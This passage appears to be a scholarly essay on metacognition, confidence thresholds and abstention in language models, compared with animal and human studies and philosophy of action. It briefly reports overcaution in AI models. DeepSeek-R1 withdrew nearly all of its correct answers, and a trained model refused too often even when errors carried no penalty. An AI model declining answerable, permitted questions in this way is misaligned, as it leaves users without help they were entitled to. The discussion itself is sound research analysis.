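Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, looked for a gap between knowing and doing in 16 language models from eight developers. Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its median across the eight domains. The models then received tasks with two parts from different domains. For each part, they could go ahead, use a tool or defer.

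The main measure is the confident failure rate:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{weak-domain parts attempted and answered wrongly}}{\text{all weak-domain parts}}$$

Despite its name, the measure contains no confidence rating. A model counts as confident because it went ahead.

Wang compared four conditions. In the first, the models had no information about their abilities. In the second, they saw their scores from the earlier test. In the third, they also received an instruction on how to act on the scores. In the fourth, outside software used the scores to decide which parts a model could attempt.

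| Condition | Confident failure rate | Share of all parts handed over | Accuracy on parts attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 10% | 36% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 15% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 0.514 | 24% | 38% |
| Outside routing | 0.143 | 54% | 46% |

The failure rates are averages over all 16 models. The other columns cover 11 models and include strong domains. The accuracies are calculated from Wang's figures for attempted parts and correct answers.

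Showing the models their scores did not help significantly, but adding an instruction did, although Wang writes in the abstract that only outside constraint works. Routing produced a much larger fall. Wang concludes from this that models have useful knowledge of their abilities but lack the control to act on it, and that developers should build that control outside the model.

### What the fall in failures means

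Handing over a part never counts as a failure, so forced deferral automatically lowers the measure. Software that took away three-quarters of the weak-domain parts at random would cut a failure rate of 0.600 to 0.150, almost exactly the result of routing, without any information about the model's abilities.

The table allows a fairer comparison. Under routing, the models' accuracy on the parts they still attempted rose from 36% to 46%, so the software chose better than chance. But the models also attempted far fewer parts, and the share of all parts they completed correctly on their own fell from 32% to 21%.

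Whether the whole system improves depends on the person or tool that takes over. If it is always right, overall success rises from 43% to 75%. In a separate test, Wang found that those taking over were right only 50% of the time. With help that accurate, routing about half the parts raised success from 37% to 47%. Routing the same number of parts at random would have raised it to about 44%, because the helpers were better than the models.

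The experiment also doesn't show that the models had good information and ignored it. The software used scores from an outside test, so it replaced the models' monitoring as well as their control. When Wang used the models' own confidence to choose which 48% of parts to hand over, the failure rate fell by about half. Choosing the parts at random would be expected to work nearly as well. This suggests that the models' confidence was a poor guide to which of these parts would fail, which is Pekka's problem rather than Aino's.

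MIRROR's other measures of self-knowledge do not establish whether models know better than they act. The "MIRROR gap" is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it answers freely. Wang takes the positive gap for every model as a sign of overconfidence, but an absolute difference cannot be negative, and this one doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A secondary index is this gap minus the share of weak-domain parts without a confident failure. Wang interprets a negative value as a sign that a model knows better than it acts, but a model that never failed would get the lowest value possible for its gap.

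Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The main graph covers 10 models according to its heading but 16 according to its caption. Wang reports a 76% fall in confident failures in most places but 62% in a comparison with other benchmarks, and reports a fall of about 60% for each of the two task formats with routing. The highest failure rate without information is 0.937 in the text, but the results table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. These conflicts don't reverse the direction of the result, but the exact size of the fall deserves little weight.

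Wang accepts that the models may lack the relevant information when they choose an action, or may have it and fail to use it. Most of the models were open-weight, and several date from 2024.

### Keeping and withdrawing answers

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery avoids the problem with forced deferral by comparing what a model does with its right and wrong answers. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 items and calculated

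$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws at random scores zero, no matter how often it withdraws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39 percentage points across five kinds of task and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 32, so whether they withdrew depended on whether they were right.

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct on the tasks scored for accuracy. Under MIRROR's measure, a model that did this would have almost no confident failures and would appear to have excellent self-control. Cacioli suggests that reasoning at length raises enough doubt to make R1 cautious about everything, but another reasoning model in the battery, Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all its answers.

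The same model can also behave very differently from one task to another. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 scored zero on questions designed to test calibration and 59 points on social reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 8 points on learning tasks to 93 on tasks about magnitudes. Some of this variation is probably noise, because some scores are based on very few errors. Sonnet 4.6 made only two errors on the 88 magnitude items, and GLM-5 made five on social reasoning.

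Cacioli found only a weak correlation (0.17) between how selectively models withdrew answers and how often they answered without first asking for a hint. With 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Unlike Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 both withdrew wrong answers somewhat selectively and asked for hints on some items (14%).

A July 2026 survey of metacognition in language models likewise concluded that models' self-assessment seldom leads to reliable changes of strategy.

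### A link that works in one task and not another

These results are compatible with the steering experiments, in which lowering a model's confidence made it abstain more. Those experiments show that confidence affects abstention under the conditions tested, but not how much it matters in other tasks or whether the model defers at a sensible level of confidence.

Suppose a model has 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% confidence in the four parts of a job and defers when its confidence is below 60%. It will defer on two parts. If a second job has the same confidence levels but its wording lowers the threshold to 20%, the model will attempt all four parts, as if its confidence had no effect. But if researchers lower its confidence by 20 points in both jobs, it will defer on three parts of the first and one part of the second. Confidence therefore influences its decisions in both jobs, and the problem in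 the second is that the threshold is too low.

The link between confidence and action can also be weak, so that wording or habit usually outweighs confidence. Gemma behaved somewhat like this when its use of a stated threshold depended on how the prompt was phrased. Or the link may be absent in a task, for instance if instructions make an agent call a tool at every step. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart using a benchmark that records only what a model did. They could distinguish them by steering the model's confidence during the benchmark and measuring how much deferral changes at several levels of confidence.

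Showing a model its test scores is a different intervention. A score of 40% in spatial reasoning describes a whole domain, so a model may still have good reason to be confident about a particular spatial question. The model may also have no practice in turning a score into a decision, which could explain why an instruction helped when the scores alone did not. In the table above, however, the instruction mostly made models defer more often and hardly changed their accuracy on the parts they kept.

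### Training the link

If models lack practice, training might supply it. Wang cites a 2025 study by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between models' knowledge and their actions. The reinforcement-learning method described earlier for tool-calling agents has a similar aim.

Developers can also train a model's confidence signal without training how the model acts on it. The reasoning models that learned to predict their own confidence became more efficient, apparently because their existing control processes could already use better monitoring. People may need practice with the particular task. In one of Krueger's studies, experience seemed to improve how people allocated study time on a spatial task but not on a verbal one.

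To show that training has strengthened the link between a model's confidence and its actions, developers need to rule out a simple increase in caution. A model that learns to hand over half its work at random will halve its confident failures. A better test is to compare the model before and after training while it hands over the same share of its work, and check whether it now keeps more of the tasks it can do. The test should include unfamiliar kinds of task, because a model that learns when to defer on arithmetic may still attempt every spatial problem.

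## Who sets the confidence threshold

A model with accurate confidence can still answer too many questions if its threshold is too low. If a person raises the threshold, we can ask whether the model or the person controls which questions the model answers.

### One chatbot, four thresholds

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot has an answer with a 70% chance of being right. A correct answer is worth 1 point, and referring her to a pharmacist is worth 0.

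At first, a nurse checks every answer, so an error costs only 1 point. The best threshold under the rule for abstaining is 50%, and the chatbot should answer because it gains 0.4 points on average. Then the clinic stops the checks, and an error costs 9 points. This raises the best threshold to 90%, and the chatbot should abstain because the same answer would now lose 2 points on average.

Four chatbots could all answer this patient under the old penalty and refer her under the new one, yet differ in what changes their confidence threshold.

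With a *fixed cut-off*, code outside the model hides any answer below 50% confidence, and that threshold stays in place until an engineer changes it to 90%. MIRROR also used routing outside the model, so the model didn't make the decision there either.

With a *trained threshold*, developers reward correct answers and penalise errors during training, and the model learns when to abstain. To raise the threshold from 50% to 90%, they have to retrain the model with a larger penalty.

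A *stated threshold* is written into the prompt, for example as an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 50% confident. If someone at the clinic raises the figure to 90%, the model starts referring the patient, even though its weights haven't changed.

With a *self-revised threshold*, the chatbot finds out how its answers turned out and moves the threshold itself. Suppose it looks at answers whose confidence was close to the threshold θ. If *r̄* is their average score, it applies the rule

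$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.05\,\bar{r}$$

so the threshold rises by 5 percentage points for every point these answers lose on average. If the chatbot's confidence is calibrated, the first rounds after the nurse stops checking go as follows.

| Round | Threshold | Average score of answers near it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −4 | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | −2 | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | −1 | 85% |

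The threshold settles at 90%, where gains and losses balance. The rule also corrects for overconfidence. If answers given with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time, each would lose a point on average and the threshold would keep rising. With a fixed 90% threshold, those losses would continue. But a clinic seldom learns whether each piece of advice was right, so the self-revised threshold may be hard to use.

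### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks set thresholds too, often without stating them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore always the better choice, and the threshold is in effect zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the other gave some credit for "I don't know".

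"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target and the matching penalty for wrong answers to each question, for example 50% with a penalty of 1 or 90% with a penalty of 9. It argues that stating the target matters more than choosing the ideal one. If the penalty is secret, a bold model does best under some penalties and a cautious model under others. If test-makers state the penalty, a single model can adapt to all of them.

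Some training methods use a fixed penalty for wrong answers that the prompt does not mention. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the confidence thresholds at 50% and 99%. Each penalty requires its own trained model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to follow any confidence threshold. They varied the threshold at random from question to question and stated it in the prompt, along with the penalty for errors. The model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. They had more success training the model to report its confidence and then comparing that with the threshold, which moved the decision about whether to answer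 back outside the model.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure mainly to one step in the training algorithm. The algorithm generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Penalty | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Training signal for abstaining | Training signal for the error |
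|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | 0 and −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | +1 | −1 |

The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same training signal in both cases. The size affects the signal only when a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions together, which was rare. He and colleagues dropped the division, so the signals in this example become ±0.5 and ±4.5. To stop the largest penalties from dominating training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which leaves the best threshold unchanged.

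The resulting model was built on the small Qwen3-4B-Base. When the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 1 hardly changed.

At the highest target, 90%, accuracy reached only 81%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 points. Adjusting the threshold through instructions is of little use when the model's confidence does not distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones.

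The model may have learned which sorts of question to answer at each target, rather than how to compare a confidence value with the target. He and colleagues do not assume that a single level of confidence underlies all its decisions. But on competition maths, it kept responding smoothly to targets of up to 95%, although no target in its training exceeded 90%, so it seems to have learned more than a separate response to each target.

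Developers might still get better results by having a separate system decide which of the model's answers to give. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a learned selector of this kind, using thresholds absent from training. The clearest result was on trivia, where the selector answered more questions than a calibrated confidence filter and a smaller share of its answers were wrong.

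### The case for the designer

The clinic's engineer set the confidence threshold at 90% because she knew that the nurse had stopped checking the chatbot's answers. She was trading off wrong advice against unhelpful silence. Nothing in her filter represents nurses, patients or harm. The code applies the threshold she chose, much as a thermostat applies the temperature someone set. On this argument, the control belongs to the engineer, even if the chatbot monitors its own answers.

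One reply is that the same reasoning would disqualify animals. Experimenters choose what a monkey gets for a correct answer and for opting out. They also choose the penalty for an error, typically a time delay (Langland-Hassan, *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*). Those payoffs determine the monkey's best threshold, and evolution has already shaped how much the monkey likes each food. Koriat and Goldsmith likewise set the penalties for the Haifa students, yet nobody concludes that the researchers controlled the students' answers.

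This reply is only partly right. Experimenters set the payoffs, but the monkey or the student has to find the threshold. The students' thresholds differed from the ideal ones, so the experimenters had not set them. The clinic's engineer, by contrast, sets the threshold directly. Developers who choose a penalty are more like the experimenters, because they leave training to find the behaviour that suits it. The comparison with animals therefore supports the trained threshold better than the fixed cut-off.

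### Triggers and wiring

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, divides the credit more precisely by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

In all four chatbots, a confidence of 70% triggers a referral to a pharmacist. The structuring cause is whatever explains why 70% is now low enough to trigger one.

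- For the fixed cut-off, it is the engineer's code.
- For the trained threshold, it is a history of rewards and penalties.
- For the stated threshold, training explains why the model follows a target, and the person who typed "90%" explains why it follows this one.
- For the self-revised threshold, it is the chatbot's own losses, together with the rule that someone wrote for learning from them.

Dretske held that behaviour counts as a system's own action only if the system learned the link between its internal state and the behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state partly because of the correlation. A trained threshold can meet the same condition if the model learned to abstain in low-confidence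 states because those states correlated with errors. A fixed cut-off does not meet it, because the engineer noticed the correlation and the chatbot learned nothing from it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned why the wiring has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it does assume that these things are not agents, which the learning requirement is supposed to justify. Dretske also denied that anything artificial could be an agent, arguing that artificial things are not products of learning. That is hard to maintain about a neural network whose behaviour comes from training.

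Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because an ordinary image classifier satisfies them, and so adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how a system's outputs change its later inputs. The chatbot's decision to refer a patient may not meet this condition if it ends the exchange, because the chatbot then receives no further input. A model that learns by reinforcement to reason before deciding comes closer to meeting it, because each sentence the model writes becomes part of its later input.

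### Being ready to adjust

Dretske and Butlin look for ownership in a system's past. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the causes of a movement do not determine whether it is an action. In passages quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013), he asks whether the person guides the movement as it happens, which means she can adjust it to compensate for interference, even if she never does. A driver who coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed, and never touches the brake is still guiding the car if she is ready and able to intervene.

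In Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill, a chatbot with a fixed cut-off resembles the car, and the engineer watching its error rate resembles the driver. A chatbot whose threshold was set by training also resembles the car once training has ended. Butlin would still count a system frozen after reinforcement learning as an agent, because of how it acquired its behaviour. For Frankfurt, that history is not enough if the system can no longer adjust.

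The verdict also depends on what counts as interference. If patients start asking harder questions, even a fixed cut-off compensates, because the model's confidence falls and more patients go to the pharmacist. A fixed cut-off does not compensate for a higher cost of errors or for overconfidence, but the self-revised threshold does. The self-revised threshold could stay at 90% for a year because the results were good and still meet Frankfurt's condition, if losses would have changed it.

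Frankfurt's account also requires that the mechanism guiding a movement be identifiable with the person, a condition that is harder to apply to software. Some mechanisms adjust a body's movements without meeting this condition. Similarly, a separate program that revises the threshold may guide the chatbot's answers without that guidance being the chatbot's own.

Proust's account of how animals opt out places such a mechanism inside the animal. As Langland-Hassan describes it, her "double accumulator" model has two parts. When a monkey judges whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, the first accumulator gathers evidence for both answers until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The second adjusts that threshold according to the monkey's past successes and failures, much as the clinic's revision rule does. If the monkey has been answering too readily and losing rewards, it will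 need more evidence next time.

Langland-Hassan objects that the adjustment might concern the task rather than the monkey's confidence. The monkey could be learning how difficult a trial can be before answering is no longer worthwhile. The psychologist Josef Perner argues that judging a trial to be difficult requires no more self-awareness than judging a room to be hot.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions if "difficult" refers to some visible feature of the question. Suppose an update improves the chatbot's knowledge of medicines. The questions look the same as before, so a chatbot using a cut-off based on their appearance would keep referring the same patients until it learned a new cut-off. A chatbot using a confidence threshold could answer more questions with the threshold still at 90%. If "difficult" instead means "difficult for this chatbot", difficulty changes along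 with confidence, and we can't tell the two descriptions apart from behaviour alone.

### Three tests of ownership

A confidence threshold might belong to a system because the system contains it, because it changes when the consequences of the system's decisions change, or because the system revises it from feedback.

| Threshold | Inside the system? | Moves when costs change? | Revised from feedback? |
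|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | Only if the filter counts as part of the system | No | No |
| Trained | Yes | No, once training has ended | Only during training |
| Stated | The ability to follow it is inside; the number comes from the prompt | Yes, if someone states the new target | No |
| Self-revised | Yes, if the revision rule is inside too | Yes, once the new costs affect its results | Yes |

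Where the threshold is stored is the weakest test of who set it. A developer could train a model to imitate the fixed cut-off's decisions, which would move the 90% rule from the code into the weights. The same engineer would still have chosen the rule for the same reason, and it would be no more responsive to the nurse's absence.

Requiring a system to revise its threshold from feedback is too strict, because a pharmacist who learns that nobody will check her advice can become more careful at once, before she has made a mistake. The requirement is also too easy to meet. The clinic's revision rule is one line long, and adding it to a spam filter would hardly give the filter control over its own cognition. People also remain involved in the decision when a system uses feedback. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that computes the abstention threshold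 from a set of questions and answers, but somebody still chooses the risk tolerance.

The best of these tests is whether the threshold shifts when the stakes change, because it separates setting the stakes from finding the threshold. The clinic can decide how bad an error is and still leave the pharmacist to judge when to speak. By this test, the stated threshold counts as the model's own more than the trained one does, even though its number comes from outside the model.

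But a target of 90% in the prompt spares the model the hardest part, which is choosing a threshold. The Haifa students were told only the penalty for an error and had to set their own. A comparable test would be to tell the chatbot that the nurse no longer checks its answers, without giving it a number, and see whether it refers more patients. GPT-4o did abstain without a numerical threshold, but the stakes were constant in that phase of the experiment, so the result does not show that its threshold would change with the stakes.

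## Whether control defines metacognition or is evidence for it

The clinic's four chatbots all act on a confidence of 70%, either answering the patient or referring her to a pharmacist. A fifth chatbot might calculate the same 70% just as accurately but always answer, regardless of its confidence. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this chatbot would lack metacognition or have it without using it. Some also doubt that the other four have metacognition.

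### Three positions

The philosopher Joëlle Proust makes control part of the definition of metacognition. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes metacognition as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. Cognitive activity here means activity with an informational goal, such as remembering a name. A monkey can have these abilities without a concept of memory. According to *How does metacognition work?*, the brain can predict success from the timing, strength and coherence of its own activity, rather than from what that activity represents.

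Proust does not always include control in her definition of metacognition. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she defined it as the capacities by which one cognitive subsystem evaluates or describes another.

Carruthers and Perner instead require a system to represent its own mental states. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a metacognitive process must be about another process, and that controlling that process is not enough. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not generally considered metacognitive. The brain also checks unattended sights and sounds for relevance, which is why people notice their own name across a noisy room. This check is about the name and does not represent the person's hearing of it.

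Carruthers and Williams do not require metacognition to involve concepts. Someone can think "that might be dangerous" about a shadow in the forest without realising that the shadow is a bear. An animal might likewise represent its own uncertainty without recognising it as uncertainty.

Both sides cite the same paper by Nelson and Narens. In its framework, the meta level controls the object level, which Proust emphasises, and also contains a model of it, which Carruthers and Williams emphasise. The paper therefore does not settle whether the control or the model makes a process metacognitive.

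On a third view, regulation is only evidence of an inner evaluation, which could exist without regulation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how neuroscientists used the rates at which rats and monkeys declined tests or placed bets as indicators of confidence. Philosophers would call this an evidential reading of control. They would call Proust's reading constitutive, because she counts control as part of metacognition.

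### Confidence with nothing to regulate

Suppose a woman in a brain scanner hears a quiz question. The answer comes to her at once, and she feels sure of it. She has to stay still and silent, nobody will ask her for the answer, and the next sound makes her forget the question. If metacognition required actual control, her feeling of certainty would not count as metacognition, but the same feeling would have counted if the researcher had given her a button to press.

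Feeling sure often ends a search of memory, and a defender of the requirement could say that it regulates thought in this way. But here the answer came before she had begun to search.

Stroke patients L3 and L5 are a real example of a similar problem. They could tell a researcher fairly well which word pairs they would forget, but these judgments did not guide their restudy sensibly. It would be odd to say they had no metacognition about the pairs. If telling the researcher counts as control because the patients' confidence affected what they said, then the polling program that prints its margin of error would also meet the control requirement.

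### What a capacity for control requires

A more plausible version of the requirement is that an agent needs only the capacity for control. Proust's description of metacognitive feelings as ones that agents "can use (or decide not to use)" fits this version. The woman in the scanner has this capacity but lacks an opportunity to use it.

It is hard to say what "can" means here. With one more line of code, the polling program could stop interviewing when its margin of error fell to 2 points. If that possibility were enough, any system that produces an error bar would have the capacity. The link between confidence and action therefore has to exist already. One way to check for it is to give the system an option, change nothing else about it, and see whether its confidence affects its choice.

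GPT-4o would probably pass even when it couldn't abstain, because its confidence predicted which questions it declined as soon as it was given the option, without retraining. A model that needed further training before its confidence affected anything would fail.

Defined this way, the requirement is not too easy to meet, but it awkwardly implies that a person could lose her metacognition for an afternoon. Suppose a drug taken at noon blocked the path from confidence to decisions until evening but left the confidence itself intact, as may have happened to Lak and colleagues' rats. She would have no metacognition during those hours, even though she could tell her right answers from her wrong ones as well as before. It seems more accurate to say that she temporarily lost the use of it, which favours treating control as evidence for metacognition rather than as part of its definition.

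Anyone who accepts that reading has to explain why an unused signal counts as an evaluation. Suppose a man's hand warms slightly whenever he is about to make a mistake. A researcher with a thermometer could predict his errors, but if nothing in him responds to the warmth, he is not evaluating himself. The same doubt applies when researchers can decode a confidence signal from a language model but the model may never use it.

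Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, suggests a condition between the two readings. In genuine metacognition, information about one cognitive subsystem serves as input to another. The warm hand does not meet this condition, but the patients' judgments do, because they affected what the patients reported, whether or not they also affected restudy. The polling program would meet it only if its printing routine counted as a cognitive subsystem, which few people would accept.

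### Jumping rope and seeing in the dark

Ordinary movement is a problem for the idea that monitoring and control together are sufficient for metacognition, whether or not control is strictly necessary. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to her arm and predicts where her hand should be a moment later. If it predicts 20 centimetres of movement and her senses detect 17, it corrects the difference.

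Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, think a definition based on monitoring and control would make nearly all behaviour metacognitive, including that of mountain goats climbing rocks soon after birth. They call this result "pan-metacognition". Langland-Hassan uses motor control to object to a related proposal, that representing the content of one's own states without concepts is enough for metacognition. Under that proposal, swatting a fly and jumping rope would be metacognitive.

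The encyclopedia credits Nagel with a similar objection about keeping one's balance. In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, Nagel discusses how the brain combines the senses, which gives more weight to whichever sense is currently more precise. If σ_v and σ_t are the standard deviations of the errors in vision and touch, the best weight for vision is

$$w_v = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

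Suppose a person can locate a cup by touch to within 2 centimetres. In daylight, vision is accurate to within 1 centimetre and gets 80% of the weight in the person's combined estimate. At dusk, vision's error grows to 4 centimetres and its weight falls to 20%.

A noisier image makes a wider spread of neurons fire, which automatically reduces the influence of vision, so no separate system has to measure the error and adjust the weights. Nagel therefore concludes that this process is not metacognitive, even on Proust's definition of metacognition as one subsystem evaluating another. The example also shows that a causal link from reliability to behaviour is not enough for metacognition, because blurring the image changes how much the brain relies on it even though no part of the brain has to evaluate the image.

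### Informational goals and conscious feelings

Proust replies to such objections partly by appealing to the goal of the activity. An animal at the edge of a gap needs to settle whether it can jump, and usually not whether it knows enough to jump. Balance serves to keep a body upright, not to find anything out. The appeal to goals therefore excludes balance and jumping rope, but combining sight and touch does produce information, and the polling program is also meant to obtain it.

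Proust also holds that metacognition involves conscious feelings, such as a sense of doubt. The feeling comes from cues the person is unaware of, but she can act on it or overrule it. She cannot overrule how her brain weighs sight against touch, because she never feels it happening.

On this account, feelings are useful because they let an animal weigh confidence against rewards and risks. Proust cites an experiment in which monkeys sorted patterns as sparse or dense and collected tokens for correct answers, but lost them all after an error. After seeing a pattern, a monkey could bank its tokens before answering, but this caused a delay. The monkeys tended to bank their tokens when they were uncertain.

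If a monkey holds *n* tokens, has a chance *p* of being right and finds the delay as bad as losing one token, it should bank them when

$$(1-p)\,n > 1$$

With an 80% chance of success, banking is worthwhile for eight tokens but not for three. Proust thinks combining values in this way arguably requires conscious feelings. The arithmetic alone doesn't require them, since a pocket calculator can do it. The psychologist Nate Kornell, whom Nagel quotes, thinks conscious feelings are unnecessary to explain what animals do in these experiments. Comstock (2019) argues that an animal must be conscious of what it knows to metacognize, and replies to critics who think metacognition can occur without that consciousness.

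If metacognition requires conscious feelings, no abstention experiment can establish that a language model has it. Steering the model's internal activations might show that low confidence causes it to decline a question, but researchers would still have to find out whether it felt anything.

Proust's opponents could accept the role she gives to feelings without requiring that anything be felt. To have metacognition, a system would then need a confidence signal that it could use in different decisions, weigh against other considerations and sometimes override. The brain's weighting of the senses would fail this test. Llama-3.3-70B might pass at least part of it, because the same internal directions tracked its uncertainty about answers, its stated confidence and its decisions to delegate.

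Langland-Hassan's discussion of Proust gives some support to judging a system by how it works rather than what it is made of. Proust says that metacognitive feelings represent properties of the neural activity carrying a thought, not the thought's content. But her model of how an animal sets its threshold is computational, so hardware other than neurons could run it. Metacognitive evaluation therefore cannot depend on representing neurons as such.

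### What a feeling has to mean

Nagel accepts that people have these feelings but doubts that a feeling can guide thought unless the person takes it to be about her own mental state. In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve then rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because recalling so many was hard. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that background music made recall harder. The difficulty affected people's self-ratings only when they took it to be informative.

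People can also learn to reverse how they interpret a feeling. They normally judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to read. After brief training in which the easily read statements were false, participants began to associate ease with falsehood. Nagel compares this to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food.

The comparison is a problem for Nagel's view, because the cat doesn't need beliefs about can openers to come running. Similarly, an animal might learn that hesitation predicts failure without taking the hesitation to be about its own mind. The experiment on assertiveness supports the view better, since people discounted the difficulty once they had another explanation for it. But it shows only that people can interpret their feelings, not that they must do so before a feeling can guide them.

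### Opting out as a response to risk

Carruthers and Williams can explain opting out without assuming that the animal represents its own uncertainty. On their account, the animal imagines choosing "dense", expects a boring delay with no reward, and finds the opt-out button more attractive. To do this, it has to represent actions and their likely outcomes.

Results from capuchin monkeys fit this explanation. The monkeys made little use of the opt-out button when there were two possible answers and a guess had a 50% chance of being right. They began to use it adaptively when there were six possible answers and a guess had about a 17% chance. This suggests that they failed earlier because they tolerated risk, rather than because they couldn't monitor themselves.

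People can be tested more directly, because they can both opt out and report their confidence. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, predicted that people who struggle to represent mental states would still opt out sensibly but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Nicholson and colleagues later found this in autistic adults, who matched other adults on an opt-out task but gave less accurate confidence judgments. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

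Carruthers and colleagues found the same difference between tasks in further experiments with autistic children and adolescents. They also found that giving non-autistic adults a second task that required thinking about other people's minds made their explicit judgments less accurate but did not affect their performance on the opt-out task.

These results are good evidence that opting out and reporting confidence rely on partly different abilities, but they do not show that only the reports are metacognitive. Proust also expects the two to separate, and cites a study of children aged about three and a half. The children's stated confidence did not distinguish what they remembered from what they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces on the scale when they had been right.

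Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition, but they argue that anyone who takes this view can no longer treat the monkeys' ability as a first step towards human self-awareness.

### Perner's challenge

Suppose a monkey that has learned to opt out of hard line-length problems immediately does the same with hard memory problems. This would count against the associative objection, but not against Perner's suggestion that the monkey simply judges both kinds of problem to be difficult. That judgment, like the judgment that a room is hot, would depend on the monkey's own state without being about that state.

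Perner and Dienes make a related point about children and chimpanzees that look into tubes for hidden food. To predict whether a colleague will come to a meeting, I need to know whether she knows about it, but I can predict whether I will go just by knowing that there is a meeting. Similarly, a chimpanzee that doesn't know where the food is may start looking without knowing that it doesn't know.

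Langland-Hassan concedes that opting out may require only sensitivity to difficulty, but argues that this is still a step towards self-knowledge. Some philosophers think we find out what we believe by looking at the world. To find out whether I believe it is raining, I check whether it is raining, and if it is, I can conclude that I believe it is. That method does not explain how I could find out that I have no opinion about whether it is raining in San Francisco, because I couldn't learn that from any fact about the weather there.

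A judgment of difficulty could lead to a judgment about one's own knowledge through the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". "Difficult" here has to refer to the difficulty a person experiences in trying to answer, not to how hard the question is for people in general. A monkey may be able to judge this difficulty but lack the concept of knowledge it would need to form the belief.

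This explains why the opt-out experiments matter to the study of metacognition, but it does not show that the monkeys have it, because an ability can be part of self-knowledge without amounting to it. The rule also would not cover every case of ignorance. For example, I know at once that I don't know what my neighbour had for breakfast, although the question doesn't feel difficult.

### Difficult for whom?

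A version of Perner's challenge can be tested in language models. A model's confidence might reflect what it can do itself, or only which questions are hard for language models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting tried to distinguish these possibilities using 20 models and six tests of knowledge, law, maths and scientific coding. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it for a yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer.

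On the factual tests, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting then took a typical model for each test and asked it about each question 20 times. They used AUROC to compare how well its share of yeses and the average judgment of all the models predicted whether it would be right.

| Test | Model | Its own judgments | Average of all models |
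|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Maths | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific coding | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In every case, the average was about as accurate as the model's own judgments or better. But averaging cancels out individual errors, so the average could be more accurate even if each model had information about itself that the others lacked.

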